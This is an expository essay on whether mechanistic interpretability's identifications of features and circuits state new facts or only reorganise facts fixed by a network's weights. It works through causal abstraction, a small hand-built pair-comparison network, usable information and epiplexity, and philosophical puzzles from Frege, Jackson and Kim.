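# Whether identifying features and circuits in neural networks reveals new facts or reorganises known ones

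## What an identification says

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, examine the numbers a trained neural network computes between input and output, and try to pick out parts that do a recognisable job. They report their results as identifications, which are claims that something in a network is a given feature, circuit, algorithm or concept. Examples are "this direction is the concept of refusal" and "these components are the circuit for copying".

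Chris Olah introduced the name "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of posts that researchers at OpenAI began in March 2020. He wanted to distinguish the work from the then-popular heat maps that marked which pixels mattered most to an image classifier, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, compared the job to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. But a compiled program already determines everything the computer will do, and a network's weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind, determine everything the network will do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) concede at the start of *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, "we already know all the low-level causal facts". An identification may tell researchers something they could not have claimed to know from the weights,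 or it may only put known facts into a more convenient order. Which of these it does depends largely on what the identification claims, and the word "is" can express several quite different claims.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, organised in layers of units. Each unit takes a value, called its activation, on a given input. The network computes this value by multiplying the previous layer's activations by the unit's weights, adding up the products and applying a simple function to the sum. This function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Language models also have larger components, such as attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

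The activations of one layer, listed in order, define a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, such as three parts of one and minus one part of another. Researchers turned to directions because single units are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. Many now suspect that networks hold more pieces of information than they have units, along directions that are almost at right angles to each other (the superposition hypothesis). A feature is a unit or direction that researchers take to carry one piece of information the network uses.

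To find such directions they often train a second model, a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write its training goal as minimising

E[‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖²] + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

where a is the list of activations, φ(a) the list of dictionary coefficients and ψ(φ(a)) the activations rebuilt from them. A bad reconstruction makes the first term large. Heavy use of the dictionary makes the second term large, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. No meanings appear anywhere in the formula. A person or a language model supplies the label "Golden Gate Bridge" afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a given dictionary entry is active.

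A circuit is a subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a given behaviour.

The evidence for all this comes from probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations, without changing the network. An intervention changes the network's state during a run. Researchers can disable a component (ablation) or add a multiple of a direction to the activations (steering). In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input (the source), save part of its state, and paste that part into a run on another input (the base). Most of the field's precise definitions depend on this operation.

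### Three kinds of claim and four strengths of "is"

Some identifications match a behaviour with a subgraph of the network, and they can be correct about which components are involved while explaining little about how those components produce the behaviour. For example, a language model given the string "ABABA" tends to continue with "B". Researchers traced this to induction heads, attention heads that search for an earlier "A" and work together with other heads that attend to whatever followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this finding does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the earlier letters to predicting "B".

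Other identifications match a direction with a concept, as in "this is the refusal direction". They locate information in the network but usually don't specify what the rest of the network does with it. The most demanding kind matches a subnetwork with an algorithm, which requires correctly identifying the intermediate steps, the part of the network that carries out each one, and how the steps depend on each other.

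Any of these claims can have one of four strengths. At its weakest, "this direction is refusal" means that activity along the direction correlates with refusing, so a probe can use it to predict whether the model will turn a request down. On a stronger reading, the network uses the direction to refuse, so changing the activity along it changes how often the model refuses. A probe can find information that the model's main task hardly depends on. For example, probes recover parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT with over 97% accuracy. Yet Joshi and colleagues report that when Elazar and colleagues removed the information such probes exploit, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

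Saying that a subnetwork "implements" an algorithm is a stronger claim still, because it means the two would match under a whole family of changes, including changes to the intermediate steps. The strongest reading is identity. For example, calling a subnetwork *the* refusal mechanism rules out any candidate that differs from it.

A program can implement several algorithms at once, but a claim that one circuit is the mechanism of a behaviour rules out incompatible candidates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of the first case. Stochastic gradient descent is a general recipe for training networks, and Adam is a more detailed version of it. A program that runs Adam with a particular learning rate implements both recipes, so nobody has to decide which one it "really" runs. Two incompatible circuits, however, can't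 both be the mechanism of refusal. Finding several good candidates may therefore leave an implementation claim standing but overturn an identity claim based on the same data.

Papers frequently make claims higher on this scale than their evidence supports, often through a single verb or a definite article. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder of association (A goes with B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactual (for this very input, changing A would have changed B). They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the method behind each one. Roughly half the claims allow a stronger reading than the method supports. Typically, a paper reports a probe result as "the model encodes X", or describes a successful intervention as finding "the circuit".

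The figure of one half is uncertain. Language models did the coding, with human oversight for the main set. When seven models coded the same claims with the same codebook, their estimates of the share ranged from 34% to 66%, and their agreement about the strength of the wording fell below the study's preset threshold. Joshi and colleagues also apply their scale inconsistently. Their list of verbs puts "encodes" at the top level, together with "the circuit", but their checklist for authors requires only an association for "X encodes Y". In the same checklist, they class activation patching as interventional evidence and interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, although Geiger, Harding and Icard treat activation patching as another name for interchange interventions on neural networks. These problems don't justify the inflated claims, but they do suggest that the field has no settled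 scale for authors to depart from, and that a reader has to judge a claim by the experiment rather than the verb.

More is at stake when a claim about truth goes beyond the evidence. In 2023 two groups showed that a probe can classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. One of the papers, by Azaria and Mitchell, was titled "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses the case and relays an objection from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that a state carrying information about truth counts as a belief only if the system also uses it, in ways that suit its content. The probe results did not show such use, so they did not justify the word "knows". Marks and Tegmark later ran interventions to test for such use.

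Researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. Joshi and colleagues collect four uses in interpretability research: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. They use it for any subspace, interpretable or not. In causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes from data, the nearest equivalent is a factor in the world that generated the data. Williams and colleagues add a distinction from philosophy that applies to all these uses, between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that carries the information, and its content, which is what the information is about. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" may refer to a direction in the network or to a property of photographs and sentences.

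An identification needs a vehicle on one side of the "is" and a content on the other. If "feature" refers to both, then "this feature is the Golden Gate Bridge feature" hardly makes a claim. If it refers only to the vehicle, the sentence means that a certain direction carries a certain content, which could be false. Philosophers of mind have long disputed what would make such a claim true.

### Causal abstraction

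"Implements" is the only strength with an exact definition in wide use. The definition comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. The variables are the units in a network and the intermediate quantities in an algorithm. You can run either model, and you can intervene on it, for instance by holding a variable at a value you choose instead of the one its rule computes.

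Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the algorithm (the high-level one). Write Run(L, i) for all the values that L takes when it runs under the intervention i. Two translations connect the models. The function τ turns a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is then an abstraction of L when

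τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. There are two routes from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm. You can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the outcome, or you can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. The definition demands that both routes end in the same place, every time. Agreement on ordinary inputs is only a small part of that, since any two correct solutions to a task agree there.

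In the simplest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of units, and a function reads the variable's value off the group. Units that belong to no group are ignored. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every such matching breaks down into three operations: ignore some variables, merge others into one, and merge some of the values that remain. These operations only regroup what is already in the network, but an arbitrary choice of what to ignore and merge will often produce a model that violates the equation. Whether a particular grouping satisfies it depends on the network.

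Trained networks rarely divide so neatly. Suppose that two units hold two yes-or-no values x₁ and x₂ in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees, so that one unit has the activation x₁cos 20° + x₂sin 20° and the other −x₁sin 20° + x₂cos 20°. Each unit now mixes the two values, so grouping the units cannot separate them, but rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees does. An invertible re-description of this kind is called an alignment map, and the usual definition of implementation allows one to be applied before the grouping. How much freedom the definition should allow in choosing the map is disputed, because without any restriction almost any algorithm can count as the algorithm of almost any network that solves the task.

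Real matches are seldom perfect, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If source and base are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy on the task. The score compares only outputs, whereas the equation above compares every variable of the algorithm. The score also depends on which swaps the experimenter samples.

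### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network small enough to check by hand, which performs a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but no one has shown that pigeons can.

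The obvious algorithm computes three values. B₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 if not, B₂ is the same for the second pair, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree.

The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output Y. These are its weights, with one row for each unit that sends a value and one column for each unit that receives it:

```
W1 =  1 -1  0  0      W2 =  1 -1  1  0      W3 =  1
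     -1  1  0  0            1 -1  1  0            1
      0  0  1 -1           -1  1  0  1           -0.99
      0  0 -1  1           -1  1  0  1           -0.99
```

Every layer ends in a ReLU, so in the first hidden layer, unit H₁ computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and H₂ computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At most one of them is above zero, and their sum is a = |x₁ − x₂|, the absolute difference within the first pair. H₃ and H₄ do the same for the second pair, and their sum is b = |x₃ − x₄|.

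The second hidden layer combines these sums. Its four units hold ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the first two of those add up to |a − b|. The last matrix then gives

Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

and an output of 0 means "same relation". With inputs of 0 and 1 there are only four cases to work through.

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Before the last ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
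| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | same |

The network gets all four answers right, though it can go wrong on other numbers. With +0.99 instead of −0.99, the bottom row would give 1.98, and two unequal pairs would come out as "different". Replacing 0.99 with exactly 1 would drop the two middle rows to 0, and the answer would always be "same".

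We match the algorithm to the network by assigning B₁ to the units H₁ and H₂, and B₂ to H₃ and H₄. We read B₁ as 1 when the activations of H₁ and H₂ are equal, which happens only when both are 0, and we read B₂ from H₃ and H₄ in the same way. We read C as 1 when Y is 0, and ignore the second hidden layer. In one interchange intervention, the base input is (0, 0) and (0, 1). The first pair is equal and the second is unequal, so Y is 0.01. If we replace the activations of H₁ and H₂ with those from a run whose first pair was (1, 0), a and b are then both 1, and Y falls to 0. The algorithm gives the same result, because C becomes 1 when B₁ is set to 0 while B₂ is 0. With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, there are 256 such swaps for B₁, and the network's and algorithm's results match in all of them.

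A slightly different identification fails, namely that H₁ alone records whether the first pair is equal. H₁ is 0 when the pair is equal, but it is also 0 when the pair is (0, 1), so its value does not determine the value of B₁ and the definition already rules out the claim. In the 256 swaps with H₁ alone, the network and the algorithm still agree on 176, or 69%. A unit with no effect on the output would reach 50% by chance. Someone who had not worked out what the 69% represents might mistake it for partial confirmation.

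Correct outputs also don't guarantee that a network computes them the way the algorithm does. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the algorithm with another circuit that gives the same output on every input. One variable in this circuit records whether the first pair is equal. A second computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies this second variable. Probing would show that the first variable correlates perfectly with whether the first pair is equal, but nothing in the circuit uses it, so swapping it alone never changes the output. The statement "this variable compares the first pair" is therefore true of that circuit as a correlation but false as a claim about use. The same statement about the two units in the network is true in both senses.

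Somebody who had only the three matrices could have derived all of this with a few lines of algebra. Such a derivation is no longer so easy when training sets the weights. Geiger and colleagues write in *Causal Abstraction* that looking at the weights of a network trained on this same task "provides no insight" into whether it implements the algorithm. They found the match only after learning a rotation of a hidden layer. Yet the trained weights determine whether the network implements the algorithm just as fully as the hand-made ones do.

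Even in the hand-made network, the statement "these two units compare the first pair" depends on more than the weights that feed the units. H₁ responds when x₁ is the larger number and H₂ when x₂ is. Saying that together they *compare* the pair means that it doesn't matter later which of them responded, and this is true because the first two rows of W2 are identical. The statement combines facts from two matrices, omits the direction of the inequality and gives the right result for 256 interventions. All of this follows from the numbers in the box above, so what does the statement add to them?

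## New facts about a network whose weights are known

A sceptic can answer "nothing", and has a short argument for it:

1. A network's weights, architecture and input fix every activation and the effect of every intervention.
2. The investigator has the weights, the architecture and the inputs.
3. Whatever follows from what an investigator already has is not a new fact.

If all three premises are true, an identification never states a new fact. It may still be useful, like the index of a book, which lists only what the book already contains. The sceptic doesn't deny that circuits exist or that people can be wrong about them, but holds that the weights already determine whether each identification is true.

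### Having the weights

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues imagine a science of the mind whose researchers could record brain activity in any detail and change it with limitless precision. Neuroscientists are nowhere near being able to do this, but neural network researchers can do the equivalent, because anyone with the weights can read any activation and make any intervention. The only limit Geiger and colleagues name is how much computation the tools need.

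The word "has" can mean two things, so this may not settle premise 2 in the sceptic's favour. The file an investigator downloads contains no activations or effects of interventions. She can get any of them by running the network, but each run covers only one input and one intervention, and the number of possible runs is enormous. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that would now count as tiny, has 144 attention heads. These form 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and any of them might be the circuit for some behaviour. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 10²⁶ years, even with a single input.

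So premise 2 is true if it means that the investigator has the numbers from which everything else follows, but not if it means that she knows everything that follows. On the first reading, the argument depends mostly on premise 3.

Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that somebody could in principle set out a language model in full as one giant composite function, but that this description alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. The sceptic can agree, because the argument above is only about facts, and a person may know all the facts about a thing and still lack an explanation of it.

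### Coarse and fine-grained facts

Whether premise 3 is true depends on how finely you divide facts. The coarsest method in common use treats a fact as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which it holds. Learning the fact means ruling out the other worlds. An investigator who knows a network's weights has already ruled out every world in which the network has different ones. Whatever follows from the weights holds in all the worlds that remain, so identifying a feature or circuit can't rule out any more of them, and premise 3 is true for facts divided this coarsely.

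But this method also implies, implausibly, that there is only one mathematical fact, because mathematical truths hold in every possible world. By this method, "1 + 1 = 2" and "83 × 97 = 8,051" state the same fact, and nobody would ever have learned a new one from a proof. If interpretability researchers find nothing new in this sense, the same is true of mathematicians who prove theorems.

A finer method treats a fact as a structure built from objects, properties and relations. By this method, the two equations express different facts because they contain different numbers. Likewise, "H₁ and H₂ add up to |x₁ − x₂|" expresses a different fact from the list of weights that implies it.

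Even this method can't separate some sentences that plainly differ in what we can learn from them. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised this problem in "On Sense and Reference" (1892). In the standard example, "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" is an old name for the morning star. Both turned out to be the planet Venus. Anyone can tell that Hesperus is Hesperus, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, even though both sentences only relate Venus to itself. Frege's solution was that a name has a sense, a way of presenting its object, as well as the object itself. The two sentences differ in sense, so they express different thoughts.

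Philosophers disagree about what a person learns from such a sentence. Sassarini (2025), in *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?*, classifies their answers using the example of Jane, who knows that Hesperus is the brightest planet in the evening and then hears that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Followers of Frege hold that Jane learns a new proposition. Contextualists hold that the proposition is an old one, but that we can't truthfully say Jane knew it under the name "Phosphorus" until she heard the news. Others, such as Nathan Salmon and Timothy Williamson, hold that she knew it all along. The dispute is largely about the verb "know". Whichever view is right, Jane has also made a discovery, because she can now rule out worlds in which the brightest planet in the evening is not the brightest in the morning.

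Suppose researchers report that entry 4,112 in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the refusal direction. If "the refusal direction" is just their name for entry 4,112, readers learn very little. Sassarini gives a similar example, in which somebody overhears talk of a James and then of a Jimmy, and later finds out that they are the same man. If the phrase is short for "the direction whose removal stops the model from refusing", readers learn more. The report then mentions an effect on refusals, which "entry 4,112 is entry 4,112" does not, so structured facts are already fine enough to tell the two apart. But unlike Jane, an investigator who has the weights and the dictionary has no worlds left to rule out, because together they fix what removing entry 4,112 would do.

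She may still have had something left to investigate, because whether a truth could have been otherwise is a separate question from how people come to know it, as Saul Kripke showed in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* recounts his view that water is H₂O in every possible world, since a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had other molecules would not be water. Yet nobody could have discovered this by reasoning alone. Kripke also pointed out that a person can learn from a computer that a number is prime. The number could not have failed to be prime, and a mathematician could prove it, but this person's evidence is that a reliable machine gave a certain answer. Most knowledge of neural networks is like that. An interchange intervention, for example, is an experiment with samples and error bars, even though someone could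 in principle have derived its result from the weights.

### A new guise for an old fact

Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about another investigator who supposedly has all the facts, Frank Jackson's Mary. She is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical, although he later changed his mind.

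A popular reply is that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* traces the basic idea to Terence Horgan, who wrote in 1984 that experience gives Mary a "first person ostensive perspective" on a property she already knew about. She can now think of it as "that kind of property" while looking at the colour. Brian Loar developed this into the theory that Mary acquires a recognitional concept, an ability to recognise a kind of experience when she has it. On Loar's account, the concept picks out the physical property directly, without relying on another property.

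Loar insisted on this because he needed Mary's case to differ from that of Venus. Venus has two guises because it has two properties, being visible in the evening and in the morning. If Mary's two ways of thinking about red experiences also needed two properties, the new one might well be non-physical, and Jackson would have been right. Critics such as Stephen White doubt that Loar's direct reference can do what he wants it to do.

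For a network, this difficulty disappears. Entry 4,112 has a place in the dictionary and an effect on refusals. These properties are different, but neither is mysterious, and both follow from numbers the investigator has. So she can say that she has learned an old coarse-grained fact under a new guise.

Horgan's second complaint bears on premise 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he counts high-level truths as physical if the microphysical truths necessitate them, and objects to the assumption that Mary knows all such truths just because she has sat through the lectures. David Chalmers answers by using "physical" only for the basic truths, which Mary clearly could learn in her room. The sceptic about networks can likewise count only the weights as what the investigator has. That saves premise 2, but the investigator's case then differs from Mary's, because the investigator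 is held back by how much she can calculate, whereas in Jackson's story no amount of calculation would tell Mary what red looks like.

The philosopher C. D. Broad illustrated this difference in 1925 by imagining a "mathematical archangel" that knows all the physical truths about chemical compounds and immediately draws every logical consequence from them. Broad thought the archangel still wouldn't know the peculiar smell of ammonia. But if it had the three matrices of the network that compares two pairs, it would immediately know that H₁ and H₂ together register whether the first pair is equal. If it had the weights of a large language model, it would know the result of every possible interchange intervention. The nothing-new argument is right about the archangel, but we still have to explain how anyone else can learn from a deduction.

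### The scandal of deduction

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that the number 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime. His method didn't reveal any factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented them to the American Mathematical Society:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Every mathematician in the audience already had the number, knew the rules of multiplication, and may have known from Lucas that factors existed. The factors followed from what they had. Premise 3 therefore implies that Cole told them nothing new, which is a strong reason to doubt the premise.

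The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka named this problem the "scandal of deduction". He was echoing Broad, who had called the lack of a justification for induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, a scandal of philosophy. If a valid conclusion contains no information that the premises lacked, as many philosophers thought, it is unclear why anyone bothers to deduce. Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Deduction never increases depth information, which is everything an unlimited reasoner could get from the premises. It can increase surface information, which is what can be seen in them without bringing further objects into the argument. A geometry proof does this when it needs an extra line that the theorem doesn't mention.

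In "The Enduring Scandal of Deduction" (2009), Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected that Hintikka's solution leaves out the simplest part of logic. Arguments that use only "and", "or" and "not" never bring in further objects, so he has to count them all as uninformative. Yet nobody knows a fast general method for checking them, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. D'Agostino and Floridi look instead at the temporary assumptions a reasoner has to make to reach the conclusion. The more of these she must nest inside each other, the harder the argument is and the more she can learn from it.

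The four-row table for the pair-comparing network is reasoning of this kind. You suppose that the first pair is equal, then that it isn't, and within each supposition you do the same for the second pair. This is quick with two pairs, but with 40 the same kind of table would have 2⁴⁰ rows, more than a trillion, and anyone who found a shortcut would have learned something.

Factoring also shows that an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. Multiplying Cole's two factors takes a few minutes with a pencil. Finding them took far longer, even though the product has only one prime factorisation. Similarly, checking a proposed circuit on a sample of inputs usually takes little work compared with finding it among all the possible subsets of the network.

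### Information for a limited reader

Information theory has its own version of premise 3, the data processing inequality. Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures in bits how much X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The inequality states that for any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

so that no processing of X can make it more informative about Y. This is a theorem, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop the assumption. They describe a reader by a predictive family V, which is the set of prediction rules that she is able to use. A rule f looks at x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The remaining uncertainty is the average cost of the best rule in the family:

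H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

The cost is low when the rule gives the true answer a high probability. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for a reader who doesn't see x at all, and usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

V must also allow the reader to ignore x, so that seeing x never makes her worse off. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information and the data processing inequality holds, but the inequality can fail for smaller families.

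In the pair-comparing network, let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be the answer to "is the first pair equal?" Without any evidence, both answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. Suppose a reader can only multiply each number she sees by a weight, add up the results and turn the sum into a probability. If she sees the raw inputs, neither number alone has any bearing on whether they are equal, and no weighted sum of the two improves her predictions on average. Her best rule is to say 50% every time, so the usable information is 0. If she sees the activations of H₁ and H₂ instead, their sum is 0 for an equal pair and 1 for an unequal one, so she can get as close to certainty as she likes and the usable information is one bit. The mutual information is one bit in both cases. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*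 (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a representation holds a lot of information in so non-linear a form that a given reader can use hardly any of it.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with anything you might want to predict, since a reader with unlimited computing power could compute one from the other. But a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from the encrypted message and plenty from the plain text. An interpretability method can make the information in a network's weights usable, as decryption does for a message. The learned rotation did this for the trained network that Geiger and colleagues examined, where inspecting the weights directly gave no insight.

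Xu and colleagues write that computation can "create usable information". *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same definition, says that a feature creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. Both papers would assign the same number of bits to every example. They disagree only about whether to call those bits "new", and premise 3 depends on that word.

The definition is limited as a measure of discovery because it uses the best rule in the family, whether or not anyone has found that rule. For a single fixed question, such as the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, a broad enough family will include a rule that outputs the answer, so the uncertainty is 0 from the start. Usable information therefore suits a population of messages or networks better than a single one. Like a probe, it also measures what a reader can extract, which may be more than the network uses.

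### Known rules and surprising patterns

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, remove part of the first limit by counting the length of the prediction rule as well. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average cost of its predictions for the data X. A program that contains the answer is longer by the length of the answer, so it no longer comes free. For the best program, they call the length "epiplexity", which is the amount of structure that a reader with this time limit can find. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to her. Both depend on the reader, and a deterministic computation can increase both.

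Finzi and colleagues' clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule computes a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps after a random starting state. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned the little there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the outcome was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and learned a large amount of structure.

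In all three cases the rule and the starting state fix the outcome completely, just as weights and inputs fix activations. Computing a billion activations gives an investigator new knowledge in the sense that she didn't know those numbers before, but, like the output of rule 30, they may be no more help to her than a billion coin flips. A good identification of a feature or circuit would have to be more like the patterns under rule 54, which let a reader with limited time predict things she otherwise couldn't.

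One objection to applying this to networks is that the language models in the experiment weren't told the rule, whereas the investigator has the weights. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, points out that a trader can learn a lot from simulated prices if she doesn't know the simulator's code, but that the epiplexity can collapse once she has it.

How far it collapses depends on how much time she has to run the code. Finzi and colleagues discuss the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton with a very short rule. Some of its patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, while others stay put or blink. A reader with enough time to simulate every step doesn't need to know about these patterns, but one without it can still predict a lot by spotting the gliders and learning their speed and what happens when they collide. She needs a longer description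 than the rule, even though the rule determines every glider. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes a similar effect in physics, where running a simulation turns structure implicit in the theory into something researchers can use.

The same finding about a network's features or circuits may give an investigator a lot of information about one question and none about another. To learn what the network will output for a given prompt, she should just run it, which takes little compute and doesn't require a circuit diagram. But if she wants to know whether *any* prompt will produce a certain output, she can't run them all. The code determines the answer but gives her little help in working it out, so identifying features and circuits could be most informative here.

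All of this is hard to quantify. Finzi and colleagues' simplest estimate requires training a neural network on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a later paper that tries to use epiplexity as a training signal, notes that neither of the two existing methods can estimate it for each batch of data with little compute. Both theories clearly explain why a deduction can be informative, but they don't yet offer a practical way to score one identification against another.

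### Facts that the weights leave open

Premise 1, unchallenged so far, is true of activations and interventions, apart from small rounding differences between computers. But many identifications also refer to other things.

The pair-comparing network takes four numbers, and its matrices don't determine what the numbers stand for. In an animal experiment they might encode the shapes of four toys, while an engineer could use the same matrices in a control panel that compares the readings of two pairs of thermometers. In both places, H₁ and H₂ would register whether the first two inputs are equal, but only in the experiment would they register whether the first two toys have the same shape. Because the weights are the same in both places, even the archangel couldn't derive the fact about toys from the matrices.

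Most identifications that make headlines are like the sentence about toys. Williams and colleagues describe a feature, roughly, as a correspondence between something inside a model and an external condition that the model uses to do a task. They ask, for instance, whether language models represent causal information about real-world entities or only how words are distributed in text. Which facts would settle such a question depends on a theory of representational content, but on most such theories the weights alone are not enough.

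Training data can matter in the same way. A model can have memorised a certain email from its training data only if the email was in that data. Two training runs, only one of which included the email, could conceivably end with exactly the same weights, and the claim that the model memorised it would then be true of one model and false of the other. In practice the weights may be excellent evidence. If a model recites a 300-word email without an error, nobody will think it a coincidence. But this is an inference about the model's history from its present behaviour, and it could be wrong even if every calculation was right.

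The sceptic might respond by expanding premise 1 to cover the training data and the relevant parts of the world as well as the weights. Premise 2 would then require the investigator to have all of that information. Sometimes she has enough of it. For example, she might have a thousand photographs already sorted by whether they show the Golden Gate Bridge. The weights and the sorted photographs together determine how strongly a given direction responds to the photographs of the bridge, so she can again calculate the answer. But somebody had to look at the photographs to sort them, because the weights alone don't determine which ones show the bridge. The collection also excludes photographs that haven't been taken yet, so she can't calculate how the direction will respond to those.

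### Three senses of "new"

In one sense, a claim is new if it states a truth about the world that rules out possibilities the investigator's evidence had left open, as the discovery about Venus did for Jane. One example is the claim that language models trained on ordinary text usually develop induction heads. No single model's weights entail it, so researchers have to train or collect many models to find out whether it's true.

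"New" can also mean newly deduced. Cole's factors were new to his audience in this sense, and so was Geiger and colleagues' finding that a rotated layer of a trained network carries out the steps of an algorithm. Such a result rules out no possible world, but it does rule out things a competent person could reasonably have believed before the work was done, such as that the network solved the task in some other way. The nothing-new argument leaves out this sense of the word, because under premise 3 you have a conclusion as soon as you have the premises.

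Finally, an identification may establish a new relation between the network and something outside it, such as a bridge, a toy or an email. To check the relation, the investigator has to examine both. Such relations are often new truths about the world too, since the weights don't entail them. But if she already has all the relevant data about the outside object, as with the sorted photographs, she can deduce the relation.

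Which sense applies also depends on who has access to the weights. Many companies keep the weights of their best models private. When such a company publishes a paper about a refusal direction, its researchers have deduced the result from weights they hold, while everyone else learns a new fact about the world that they can't check by calculation.

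## Unification: what reorganising known facts can add

A researcher who deduces an identification from a network's weights learns something, but she may still not be able to explain anything she couldn't explain before. Philosophers' debate over whether identities explain anything has mostly been about the mind. In the 1950s, U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart introduced the identity theory, which holds that a sensation such as pain is the same thing as some process in the brain. Its recent defenders hold that we should believe such identities because of what they explain. In chapter 5 of *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Jaegwon Kim replied that these identities explain nothing.

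### Kim's rewriting argument

Morris (2011) sets out the standard example in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*. Physicists can explain why H₂O molecules form a lattice when their mean kinetic energy falls. They can then add three identities: temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, water is H₂O, and freezing is the formation of a lattice. It follows that water freezes when its temperature falls. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that these identities help to explain why it does.

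Kim thinks that the physics did all the explaining in the first step. The identities then served as rules for rewriting a sentence, such as replacing "mean molecular kinetic energy" with "temperature", and the new sentence stated the same fact. An explanation has to get from one fact to a different one. If an identity is true, there is only one fact, so the rewriting explains nothing further.

The same argument applies to the pair-comparing network. Algebra shows that H₁ and H₂ add up to |x₁ − x₂| and that the later layers respond only to this sum. If someone then says that the two units *are* the comparison of the first pair, Kim could answer that the algebra had already explained everything and that this identification changed only the vocabulary.

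Block replies that "explain" has two senses. Kim is right in the first sense, in which explaining why a lattice formed is the same as explaining why the water froze, because the two are a single event. In the second sense, the description matters, as it does when facts are divided finely, so a person can have an explanation of the event under one description but not under the other. Morris adds that the reply shows how an identity *could* explain something, but not that it gives the best explanation.

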